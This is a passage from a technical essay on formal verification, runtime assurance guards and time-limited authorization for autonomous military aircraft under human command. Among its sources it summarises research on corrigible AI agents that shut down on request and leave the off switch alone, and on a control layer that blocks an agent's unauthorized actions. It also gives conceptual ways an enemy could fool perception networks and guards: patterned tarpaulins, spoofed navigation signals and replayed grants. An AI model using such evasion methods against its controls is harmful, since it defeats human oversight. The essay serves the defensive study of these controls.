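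- M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds.
- M₂ always satisfies A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

In the corridor example, M₁ is the autopilot together with the physics of flight, M₂ is the camera and its network, and A is the condition that the error is at most 20 metres. The induction above proves the first line, but the second is harder to prove.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, tried to support the second line with network verification. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the car requires a stop within three seconds whenever the network classifies the light as red, so the network must do so when the light is red. They proposed grouping training examples with the same label into clusters and proving that the network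 gives that label throughout the region around each cluster. On ACAS Xu, this produced 177 proved regions from 2.7 million labelled inputs. In 125 of them, the proof ruled out every wrong label, and in the other 52 it ruled out only particular ones.

Such a contract holds only inside the proved regions. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so these regions can cover a useful part of its input space. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million input values, and a camera on the road will nearly always produce a picture outside every proved region.

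### The taxiing aeroplane

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, instead calculated the assumption from the rest of the system. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses a camera picture to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The industrial partner required that the plane never be more than 8 metres from the line, beyond which it would leave the taxiway, or more than 35 degrees off the line's direction.

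The coarsest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right strips, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the line. It divides the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. Together these give nine possible estimates. The plane starts in the centre strip, heading straight.

The researchers first assumed perfect estimates, and the model checker found no violation, so the controller itself was sound. Then they allowed any estimates and used a program to find every sequence of estimates that could end in a violation. The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption*, which a network satisfies exactly when the whole system is safe with that network.

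Suppose the plane is in the centre, heading straight, and the network wrongly places it in the left strip. The controller turns right, which takes the plane into the right strip, heading right. Going straight would now take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed 35 degrees. The next estimate must therefore make the controller turn left, and three of the nine do:

- right strip, heading right, which is correct
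- right strip, heading straight
- centre strip, heading right

The assumption allows the two wrong estimates because they lead to the right command. This requirement is much more useful than "the network is accurate", and the industrial partner used such rules to derive requirements for the network.

The proof assumes nothing about the network's design, the light or how often errors occur. It shows that the plane in the model stays within both limits as long as the sequence of estimates obeys the assumption. The assumption has seven states, and the model of controller and plane has 99. With 101 strips instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

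Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network obey the assumption, so they check it during operation. A monitor follows the estimates and aborts as soon as one violates the assumption. It can't observe the plane's true position, but it can work it out because the model has a known start and gives every command exactly one effect. The seven states correspond to the seven combinations of strip and heading that the plane can reach. If a real plane skidded on a wet taxiway, the monitor would have the wrong position and the theorem would no longer apply.

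They also measured how often a network's estimates would trigger an abort, using 11,108 pictures from the partner. In their published model, when the plane is in the right strip, the network places it there in 60.2% of cases and in the centre in the rest. It recognizes a heading to the right in only 51.6% of cases. From these figures, the estimate that follows the mistaken right turn above breaks the assumption about 26% of the time. The probability of an abort approached 1 as the run got longer for both a more accurate network and a less accurate one, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

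### Guarantees with a probability attached

If nobody can prove a limit on the camera's error, engineers can measure one. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat the camera and network as a single source of error, like e above, and use a measured bound on that error in reachability analysis.

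The bound comes from *conformal prediction*. Testers record 1,500 runs and sort the largest error from each run in ascending order. If a new run is generated in the same way as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,501. It therefore has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 1,426th recorded value, because 1,501 × 0.95 is just under 1,426. Reachability analysis then treats that value as a worst case, so the vehicle has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the calculated sets for the whole run.

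Geng and colleagues tightened the sets by giving each region of the state space its own bound and dividing the 5% among the regions. They tested this on a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley. A network estimated the car's position from blurred pictures over 90 steps. With seven regions, the widths of the sets added up to 4.36, against 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method that used a bound for each time step. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48. In 2,000 test runs, the error stayed within its bounds 95.2% of the time, just above the guaranteed 95%.

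It also does not cover the other one run in twenty. Lowering that share to one in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded runs, even with a single region.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), which the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored, Peper, Miao and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the share of runs that are safe. They divide the state space into tiles, sample the network's estimates in each, and use the samples to calculate a range for the probability of each estimate. A model checker then calculates the limit using the least favourable probabilities within those ranges. The limit holds with 95% confidence in the data.

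In the first case, a simulated vehicle must reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The proved minimum success rate was 69% from the farthest starting point and 84% from the nearest. These minimums can be very cautious. In a related experiment, the proved minimum was 58%, although every simulated run succeeded. The minimums also depend heavily on the width of the tiles. In a separate comparison, halving that width raised the proved minimum from 3.6% to 99.98%, with the same property and the same confidence in the data.

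For the car in the valley, Peper and colleagues report 99.91% from two states. In both, the car is already at or near top speed and only a few steps from the goal. The figure does not cover the difficult part, which is getting out of the valley from a standstill.

Their more original contribution is a check on whether the guarantee carries over to new conditions. They collect fresh runs and calculate the probability that the new conditions fit the ranges in the model. For four sets of runs under the original conditions, the probability was between 65% and 78%. When they added a constant bias of 2.45 units or more to the sensor, the probability fell to zero, and the real success rate dropped to 51% and, for the largest bias, to 2.5%. The check therefore catches large changes, but they left out smaller ones because they could not clearly classify them. The reported probability is the median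 over all tiles, so up to half the tiles may fit worse, whereas the most cautious version of their theorem uses the worst tile.

### What no method can decide

A patrol has no fixed number of steps, and no tool can decide, for every vehicle's software, whether it will *ever* do something forbidden. This limit follows from the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a program existed, someone could write another that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

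Rice's theorem says that if a question about what programs compute has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. "Does it ever order a release without an authorization?" is such a question. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes the related point in its title and explains why a more powerful checker would not remove the problem. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs could not solve it for machines like itself.

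The same limit applies to vehicles modeled as *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, such as patrol and approach. A variable with unlimited precision can store a counter, for example the number n as 2⁻ⁿ, and the system can add one by halving the variable or subtract one by doubling it. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a method that could decide whether any given hybrid system can reach a particular state would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

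Whether a model can reach a forbidden state is decidable if the model has finitely many states. In a model with N states, the shortest path to a forbidden state visits no state twice, so it has at most N − 1 moves, and a checker can stop once it has tried all paths of that length or less. The question is also decidable over a fixed number of steps if each step has finitely many possible inputs, because there are then finitely many runs to try. The limit must be on steps rather than seconds, because a mathematical model of a hybrid system can switch modes infinitely often within one second. Even with a step limit, reachability tools still have to approximate when states are continuous, and may return "unknown".

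Escaping undecidability does not make a check fast. With three possible inputs per step, 90 steps allow about 9 × 10⁴² runs.

Nor does undecidability rule out a proof about one particular system for unlimited time. Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car at distance D from a stop sign with speed v. It brakes at rate b, accelerates at rate A and makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

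2bD ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

Without the last term, this requires D to be at least the braking distance, v²/2b. The last term leaves room for one more interval of acceleration. At 10 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the car needs 11.4 metres instead of 10. A car that follows this rule never passes the sign, however many choices it makes.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies these limits to a question close to human command. An AI agent is *corrigible* if people can correct it and shut it down. Nayebi's formal version requires the agent to shut down on request, leave the off switch alone and create only sub-agents that do the same. Within those requirements, the agent pursues its task.

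No method can decide, for every agent in every environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating these conditions. Nayebi proves this by taking any program and building an agent that runs it, idles in the meantime, and commits a violation if the program stops. A method that judged all such agents correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof considers arbitrary agents because Nayebi has in mind an agent that an attacker has rewritten. The same paper proves that agents built to a particular design are corrigible under stated assumptions.

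Whether the agent can commit a violation becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed. Nayebi also states that a randomized program can quickly check that the probability of a violation within that horizon is exactly zero. This claim is too strong, because the argument relies on sampling runs, and sampling cannot distinguish zero from a very small number. Consider an agent that guesses a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle with 100 variables and commits a violation only if the guess is right. If the puzzle has a single solution, a violation happens once in about 10³⁰ runs. A fast way to tell this probability apart from zero would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT, which nobody has. Sampling can only show, with a stated confidence, that the probability of a violation within the horizon is below a chosen threshold.

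The authorization gate can be verified despite these limits, because it is small and its designers chose its rules. No general test exists for code that an intruder has replaced, so seL4's proof that a captured partition cannot overwrite the gate is valuable.

### An enemy in the model

The stop-sign proof treats D as a known number. According to Fulton and colleagues, most proofs about vehicles similarly assume that the system knows the positions of everything relevant, at least within some margin. These proofs also assume that the designer knows what every other agent might do and that the physics in the model is accurate enough. The model doesn't need to include how likely each of the other agents' actions is, but it must include every possible action. In war, knowing what every other agent might do is probably the hardest of the three assumptions to satisfy.

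Probabilistic guarantees assume even more. The theorem by Geng and colleagues requires the starting states and camera errors to come from fixed distributions, which may be unknown. Like the sampled bounds for large networks, such a guarantee does not cover an enemy who watches the aircraft and then chooses what its camera will see.

Suppose one picture in 10,000, across thousands of recorded patrols, makes the network misplace the road by 400 metres because of a rare pattern of shadows. An enemy who finds out can lay tarpaulins in that pattern along the whole road, so that the error occurs in every picture. By the formula at the start of this section, an aircraft directly above the road is then 200 metres off after one second, 300 after two and 350 after three, which is outside the corridor. The error rate measured correctly on the recorded patrols does not apply to this one. The check by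 Peper and colleagues would probably detect the change, but only after someone had collected new runs over the tarpaulins, and by then the enemy may have moved them.

The alternative is to prove the property for every input an enemy could choose. The corridor proof holds for every sequence of errors of at most 20 metres, but nobody can justify that limit when the enemy controls the view. The taxiing monitor needs no such limit. Someone who paints a false centre line cannot steer the modelled plane off the taxiway, because the monitor aborts first. But that person can trigger an abort at will, just as a jammer can stop the gate from ever receiving an authorization. A plane on a taxiway can stop and wait after an abort, but an aircraft in flight needs another way to stay safe.

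## Runtime guards around an unverified network

A *runtime guard* is a small verified program that monitors an unverified component and overrides it when the component is about to break a limit. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. For example, the neural network that normally steers an aircraft can stay unverified if verified software can always take over and fly a circle inside the permitted area. The aircraft circles because it cannot stop and wait in flight.

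### Monitor, switch and fallback

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the mid-1990s. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain it in a tutorial. On the example aircraft, it would repeat these steps several times a second:

1. The primary controller, here the network that follows the road, proposes a steering command.
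2. A monitor uses a model of how the aircraft flies to predict its next state under that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft within its limits from the predicted state.
4. If it could, a switch passes the network's command on unchanged. Otherwise the switch sends the fallback's command.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) condenses this to one rule, which in slightly different notation is

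u = u_net if F(x, u_net) ∈ K, otherwise u = u_back(x)

Here x is the current state, F is the model that predicts the next one, and K is the set of states from which the fallback still works. K is smaller than L, the set of all states within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it is in L, but no brakes could stop it in time, so it is not in K.

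Engineers have to prove that K lies inside L and that the fallback never leads out of K:

K ⊆ L, and if x ∈ K then F(x, u_back(x)) ∈ K

An aircraft that starts in K therefore stays within its limits for as long as it flies, whatever commands the network outputs. The proof is again by induction. If the aircraft is in K and the switch passes on the network's command, the next state is in K because the monitor has just checked that it will be. If the switch uses the fallback, the next state is in K by the second condition.

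The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining, and even after an attacker rewrites the network, as long as the attacker cannot reach the guard. However, the theorem covers only the limits in L, so a network that flies in pointless loops inside the permitted area still satisfies it.

Finding K is the hard part. For simple systems, engineers can write it as a formula in advance. For complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that the path stays within the limits and ends in a pattern already known to be safe, such as a circle. The simulation checks the path only at certain moments, which Hobbs and colleagues consider good enough for most practical purposes, but a strict proof needs an extra margin to cover the time between checks.

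### Barrier functions and shields

A *control barrier function* restricts the network's command gradually instead of replacing it. It is a function h of the state that is at least 0 exactly when the state is in K. In its simplest form, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Well inside K, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the network asked for. The guarantee is the same as for Simplex, provided that the engine, brakes or control surfaces can always deliver at least one permitted command.

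Take the car approaching a stop sign in the previous section, with distance D, speed v and maximum braking b. It can still stop if h = 2bD − v² is at least 0. If u is its acceleration, then dh/dt = −2v(b + u), and the rule becomes

u ≤ αh/(2v) − b

At 10 metres per second, with b = 5 and α = 1, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 30 metres from the sign. At 20 metres it may at most hold its speed, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. A Simplex guard would let the car accelerate until almost the last moment and then apply full braking.

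A *shield* does the same job for a model with finitely many states. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error and needs protection from its own experiments. To calculate K, a program starts with all the states in L and deletes every state in which each available action might lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. In state x, the shield then permits only

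allowed(x) = { a : every possible next state after action a is in K }

Specialists disagree about whether Simplex switches or barrier functions behave better. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a Simplex switch can *chatter*, flipping rapidly between network and fallback, and present barrier functions as the smoother alternative. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a problem of barrier functions, and describes Simplex as better suited to small computers because a barrier filter must solve an optimization problem at every step.

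### A fence in the air

Suppose the example aircraft flies at 40 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and the fallback is a level turn at 45 degrees of bank. With speed V, bank angle φ and gravity g, the radius of the turn is

R = V²/(g tan φ) = 40²/(9.81 × 1) ≈ 163 metres

The circle reaches one radius closer to the fence than the point where the turn began. If the aircraft takes half a second to start turning, it covers another 20 metres. The guard must therefore act at least 183 metres from the fence, and if the aircraft then keeps circling, it never crosses.

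That distance is for a head-on approach. An aircraft that meets the fence at an angle θ needs only R(1 − cos θ) for the turn and 20 sin θ for the delay, or 32 metres in total at 30 degrees. A guard that takes heading into account therefore interferes much less. The formula also assumes still air. A wind of 10 metres per second carries the aircraft towards the fence while it turns, and raises the required distance for a head-on approach from 183 to about 257 metres.

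Now suppose the air is still, but false satellite signals make the aircraft's navigation wrong by 200 metres, so that the fence seems further away than it is. When the guard calculates a distance of 183 metres and begins the turn, the aircraft is already 17 metres past the fence, and the turn takes it to 200 metres past. The proof remains valid because it is about the state x that the computer uses, and in that state the aircraft never crossed the fence.

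Adding 200 metres to the margin, so that the guard acts at 383 metres, would allow for the shift in position but may leave too little room for the aircraft to circle. The corridor along the road is 600 metres wide, and taking 200 metres off each side leaves 200. The fallback circle is 326 metres across and does not fit, so K is empty with this fallback. Banking at 60 degrees would shrink the circle to 188 metres, which just fits, but would put twice the normal load on the wings. An enemy who can shift the position by 200 metres could also shift it by 400.

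### The record on the F-16 and the X-62A

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16s in the autumn of 2014, has the most persuasive record. It continuously predicts the path a recovery manoeuvre would take. When that path comes too close to the terrain, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

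*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s and notes that the system contains no machine learning. The primary controller in these rescues was a human pilot, so they are good evidence for the architecture but little evidence about neural networks. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not.

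Fitting such a guard to another version of an aircraft takes work. Taiwan urged the U.S. Air Force to speed up installation on its F-16Vs after one crashed into the sea in January 2026. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the Americans released new flight-control software for testing in July. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the U.S. Navy also plans to install the system on two of its jets.

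The X-62A is a modified F-16 for trying out flight software. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard on it that blends the pilot's command with a fallback:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_back, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how much room the predicted fallback path leaves before a limit, and β sets how early the guard steps in. λ is close to 0 far from every limit and reaches 1 at a limit. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to breach an altitude floor and ceiling, a geofence and g-force limits.

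The fence and the altitude limits held every time. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point in still air. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down, so even a smooth blend can oscillate. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and the guard had no rule against this.

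A hostile pilot is a reasonable substitute for a bad network because the theorem holds for any primary controller. But a network can reverse its command many times a second, faster than a human hand can, and this might cause vibrations that the theorem's model leaves out by treating the aircraft as a point in still air.

There is less flight evidence for guards around learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a detailed simulation in which a guard steered an X-62A flown by a neural network away from a collision. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of planned real flights of such a network on the X-62A and a Learjet. The flights were to follow preplanned scenarios with no adversary and a minimum altitude that ruled out hitting the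 ground. The guard was to be tested with a scripted controller as well as the network.

*AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Military Embedded Systems) reports that an AI agent began flying another modified F-16 in 2026. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes these tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person supervises and can intervene, so a safe flight is evidence about the agent and its supervisor together.

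### A standard and a guidebook

In 2017, ASTM International published F3269-17, the first standard for runtime guards on uncrewed aircraft. It follows the Simplex design, and its 2021 revision, F3269-21, allowed other kinds of filter. Supporters see this approach as a way to certify aircraft whose main controller nobody can verify, because most of the verification work shifts to the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

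The standard allows several fallbacks behind one switch, and they can conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and cross a fence at the same moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental design that handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the fence as it climbs clear of the ground. If the fence is a national border, somebody with authority should have approved that order beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against a guard where a simple, fully verified controller would do, because a guard adds parts that can fail or be attacked.

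The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance mainly as a way to test aggressively without losing the vehicle. It describes a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software with the authority to put the system in a fail-safe condition. It warns that defining the safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is "a significant challenge", and that the wrapper itself needs verification.

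Two parts of the guidebook's advice are weaker. It suggests that machine learning may help the monitor detect anomalies, but if the decision to intervene depends on a learned monitor, the theorem no longer applies until someone proves that the monitor recognizes K. The guidebook also says that runtime assurance ensures ethical deployment by enforcing predefined constraints, which is true only for constraints that an onboard computer can check.

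### Which orders a guard can enforce

Several parts of human command are constraints of that kind.

| Order | What the guard checks | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the area | Estimated position and heading | Circle inside the area |
| Be out by the time limit | Clock and time needed to fly out | Leave early enough |
| Release only with a token | Token matches the tracked vehicle | Keep the firing circuit open |
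| Return after an abort | An abort has arrived | Fly home until a human gives a new order |
| Attack only the right vehicle | No reliable measurement | Keep the firing circuit open |

The time limit works like the fence. If the aircraft is 12 kilometres from the exit and flying away from it at 40 metres per second, it needs 13 seconds to turn around and 300 seconds to reach the exit. The guard must order the return at least 313 seconds before the limit, and earlier in a headwind.

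The authorization gate is already a very simple runtime guard for the token. Its fallback is to keep the firing circuit open, which requires no flying. The abort needs a *latched* guard, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. As in the abort formula, that condition is a new human authorization.

The last row has the same fallback as the token, which is to hold fire. This is nearly always possible and reliably prevents an attack on the wrong vehicle. But the guard, like the gate, has no variable for whether the tracked vehicle is the one the operator meant. A second network could check the first network's labels, but the protection would then rest on a measured rate instead of a theorem.

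*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts a control layer between an AI agent and a simulated robot's actions. The paper proves that, in its model, every action has to pass through this layer. The proof does not cover how well the layer recognizes bad actions, which the paper tested in 1,000 randomized trials. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed during an action, the robot still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. That may be a welcome improvement for a robot arm in a warehouse, but letting through about one unauthorized action in 26 would be unacceptable for a missile.

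### False alarms and the off switch

Operators are likely to switch off a guard that intervenes too often. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" as their second, and "prevent collisions" as their third. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers treated an intervention as justified if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

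A false alarm from a runtime guard can ruin an uncrewed aircraft's mission. If a guard checks the state ten times a second and one check in a million raises a false alarm, there will be one about every 28 flight hours. Commanders would then have a reason to ask for looser limits or a way to turn the guard off.

Pilots trust Auto GCAS more because they can turn it off. They can also interrupt a recovery, and the system does not act during landings or refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exceptions are sensible, but the theorem gives no protection in any of them. An off switch may be a reasonable compromise for the fence, but adding one to the gate would make it possible to fire without an authorization.

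### Fallbacks that are unsafe in combat

In the theorem, "safe" means inside L, which normally doesn't account for enemy fire. An aircraft circling at constant height and speed can be inside L and still be an easy target. Adding enemy fire to the limits would require a model of every weapon the enemy might use, and might leave no safe states. Auto GCAS makes a smaller compromise for low-level flying by letting pilots choose a mode with thinner safety margins, which interferes less but also protects less.

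An enemy can also trigger the fallback. False navigation signals that make the fence seem close will turn the aircraft away from a road it was supposed to watch, or keep it circling over a gun.

This is a serious objection to guards that protect the aircraft, but it matters less for human command. Under the policy, losing an uncrewed aircraft is clearly better than attacking without authorization. The exception is a weapon that protects people, such as the Phalanx gun on a ship under missile attack.

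### Guards that share sensors with the network

The theorem holds for any network but relies on one estimate of the state. Suppose satellite navigation is jammed, and the guard takes its position from the same camera and network that steer the aircraft. The tarpaulins that cause an error in the network's estimate of where the road is then cause the same error in the guard's estimate, so the guard does not intervene. Two independent position sources that are each wrong one time in 100 are both wrong one time in 10,000, but if the same trick causes the errors in both, they are both wrong one time in 100.

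Auto GCAS runs integrity checks on its hardware and software so that a failed navigation unit cannot make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Guards can also reject implausible data, such as a position that jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second. But an enemy can shift the reported position by one metre per second, which looks much like the effect of a light wind, and reach 200 metres in 200 seconds.

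Degraded sensors are a problem even without an enemy. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello (2020) analysed flight tests of an autonomous system that landed a helicopter under controlled conditions but failed in situations nobody had anticipated. Costello also used simulations to show that as sensors get worse, an aircraft eventually has too little information about its surroundings to make sound decisions. A guard needs a rule for recognizing when this has happened and a fallback that still works afterwards.

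An inertial navigation unit would be a better source of position data for the guard. It measures acceleration and rotation inside the aircraft, so false radio signals cannot affect it. But its error grows over time, and the margin at the fence has to grow with it. In the 600-metre corridor, the 326-metre-wide circle leaves 137 metres to spare on each side. Once the possible error exceeds that, circling is no longer guaranteed to keep the aircraft inside.

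## Command when the communication link is cut

The guard that brings the aircraft home after an abort works only if the aircraft receives the abort command. It cannot receive one during a *communication blackout*, when jamming, terrain or damage stops every message between operator and machine. An inertial unit can keep the aircraft inside its corridor for a while without outside signals, but no onboard instrument can detect whether the operator still wants the attack.

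### Two flights that look the same

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) studies what computers in a network can know about each other. In the paper, a machine can act only on its *local history*, which consists of its starting state, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock readings. The aircraft's history also includes everything its sensors have recorded.

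Suppose the operator has authorized an attack on a truck, and a jammer blocks every message between the operator and the aircraft from noon. In flight A, headquarters tells the operator at 12:01 that the truck belongs to an ally, and the operator sends a recall. In flight B, no such news comes and the operator sends nothing. The weather, traffic and jamming are the same in both flights.

At noon the aircraft has the same history in both flights. If the histories match at a given tick, the software takes the same action in both, so the aircraft moves to the same place and its camera records the same picture. No message arrives in either flight, so the histories also match one tick later. By induction they match for the whole blackout, and the aircraft does the same thing in A as in B. It must therefore either disobey the recall in A by continuing or abandon an attack in B that nobody recalled.

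Random choices don't help, because the software would continue with the same probability p in both flights. It would disobey the recall in flight A with probability p and abandon the attack in flight B with probability 1 − p, and these always add up to 1. A better neural network might recognize a bus and hold fire, but it would do so in both flights. Detecting the jamming doesn't help either, because the jamming is the same whether or not it is blocking a recall.

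Designers therefore must choose which error to accept. Suppose operators send a recall in one blackout out of 100. An aircraft that always continues disobeys that one recall, while an aircraft that always stops abandons the other 99 attacks. On average, stopping is better only if a disobeyed recall is more than 99 times as bad as an abandoned attack. Many commanders would judge it that bad if continuing could kill allies or a busload of civilians, but not if the weapon were a gun defending a ship. If "unrevoked" in the human-command invariant refers to what the operator has sent, the invariant requires stopping regardless of this ratio.

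The proof applies only while every link is cut, and engineers can make such blackouts rarer. In Ukraine, some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. Matthew Corbett, an Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2025, describes treetops littered with these cables. But a cable can snap, which leaves the drone cut off like the jammed aircraft.

### Two generals and a messenger

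Adding acknowledgements can do little to help, as the *two generals problem*, or coordinated attack problem, shows. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

Two generals must attack together or not at all, and any message between them may be lost. General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, which takes another message, and so on. Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no number of messages is enough. If no messages are delivered, B does not know the plan, so there is no joint attack. Now suppose that k delivered messages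 are too few but k + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general has to attack even if it is lost. Then k messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

The generals lack *common knowledge*, which a group has of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They need common knowledge of the attack to guarantee that they attack together, but each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that when any message may be lost, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the generals cannot even reach common knowledge that a single message has arrived.

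Suppose two aircraft share a target, and the ground station wants to move the authority to attack from the first to the second so that exactly one of them holds it at every moment. The two aircraft would have to switch at the same instant, and messages over an unreliable link cannot guarantee that. The station can guarantee that *at most* one aircraft holds the authority by waiting for the first to confirm giving it up before granting it to the second. If the confirmation is lost, neither aircraft can attack.

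Human command over a single aircraft requires much less than common knowledge. Suppose the operator calls off the attack and then wants to let refugees onto the road. The operator only has to know that the aircraft has stopped the attack, and one acknowledgement is enough for that. Without the acknowledgement, the road has to stay closed, possibly for hours.

A shared clock offers a way around this. Halpern and Moses note that if everyone can read the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, without any message. They also show that even slight uncertainty about timing rules out strict common knowledge. But in practice it is often enough for everyone to learn a fact within a short, known interval, and clocks with a known error can provide that.

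### A permission that runs out

A *time-limited authorization* lapses by itself unless a human renews it. The details matter, because an enemy may record messages, delay them and send them again. A sound version works as follows:

1. The aircraft generates a fresh random number, sends it to the ground station with the track number, and starts a 60-second timer.
2. If the operator approves, the ground station signs a grant containing that random number and the track number.
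3. The gate accepts the grant only if the signature is valid, the random number is the one it sent, and the timer is still running.
4. When the timer runs out, the gate deletes the authorization and opens the firing circuit.

Let t₀ be the moment the aircraft sends the number and g the moment the operator sends the grant. The grant contains a number that nobody could have known before t₀, so g comes after t₀. The timer may run slow. If the clock's error is at most 100 parts per million, which an ordinary quartz clock can achieve, 60 seconds on the aircraft take at most

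60 / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 60.006 seconds

of real time. The authority therefore ends no later than t₀ + 60.006 seconds, which is before g + 60.006 seconds. This calculation does not contain the time at which the grant arrives. If the grant arrives 16 seconds after t₀, the aircraft has about 44 seconds of authority left. If a jammer holds it back for 59 seconds, about one second is left, and after 61 seconds the gate rejects it. An enemy can shorten the authority but cannot extend it.

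Small changes to the design would break this proof. If the timer started only when the grant arrived, an enemy could record a grant, jam the original and deliver the copy three hours later, giving the aircraft a minute of authority based on an old decision. If the aircraft counted 1, 2, 3 instead of choosing random numbers, an enemy could pose as the aircraft, ask the operator to approve number 8 early, and keep the grant until the real aircraft reached number 8. Putting the time of day in the grant would work in principle, but the aircraft's clock would then have to show the right time, whereas the design above only needs it to run at nearly the right speed. Many aircraft get the time from satellite signals, which an enemy can fake.

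The release delay comes on top. In the earlier example, the missile's battery and motor start in a fixed three-second sequence. If the gate can begin this sequence at the last moment, the missile may leave 63.006 seconds after the grant. If the gate begins only when at least three seconds by its own clock remain, and the sequence never runs long, the missile leaves within 60.006 seconds. With δ for any remaining delay, the property is

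G ( release(x) → the operator sent a grant for x at most 60.006 s + δ ago )

Unlike the release formula from the second section, this one refers to what happened at the operator's console, and it holds in every blackout. Engineers can prove it with the methods used for the gate, provided that the signing key stays secret, the random numbers are unpredictable, the clock stays within its error bound, and no other path leads to the trigger. If the clock stopped, the third assumption would fail and the authority would never expire, so the gate needs a second, independent timer.

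The formula requires that somebody granted the authorization within about the last minute, not just that nobody has revoked it. The operator can therefore revoke an authorization by doing nothing, which a jammer cannot block. To keep an attack authorized for longer, the aircraft can send a new number every 20 seconds. A single lost message then does not end the authorization, as long as the operator answers the next number promptly. However, a ground station that answered automatically would satisfy the formula even with nobody watching.

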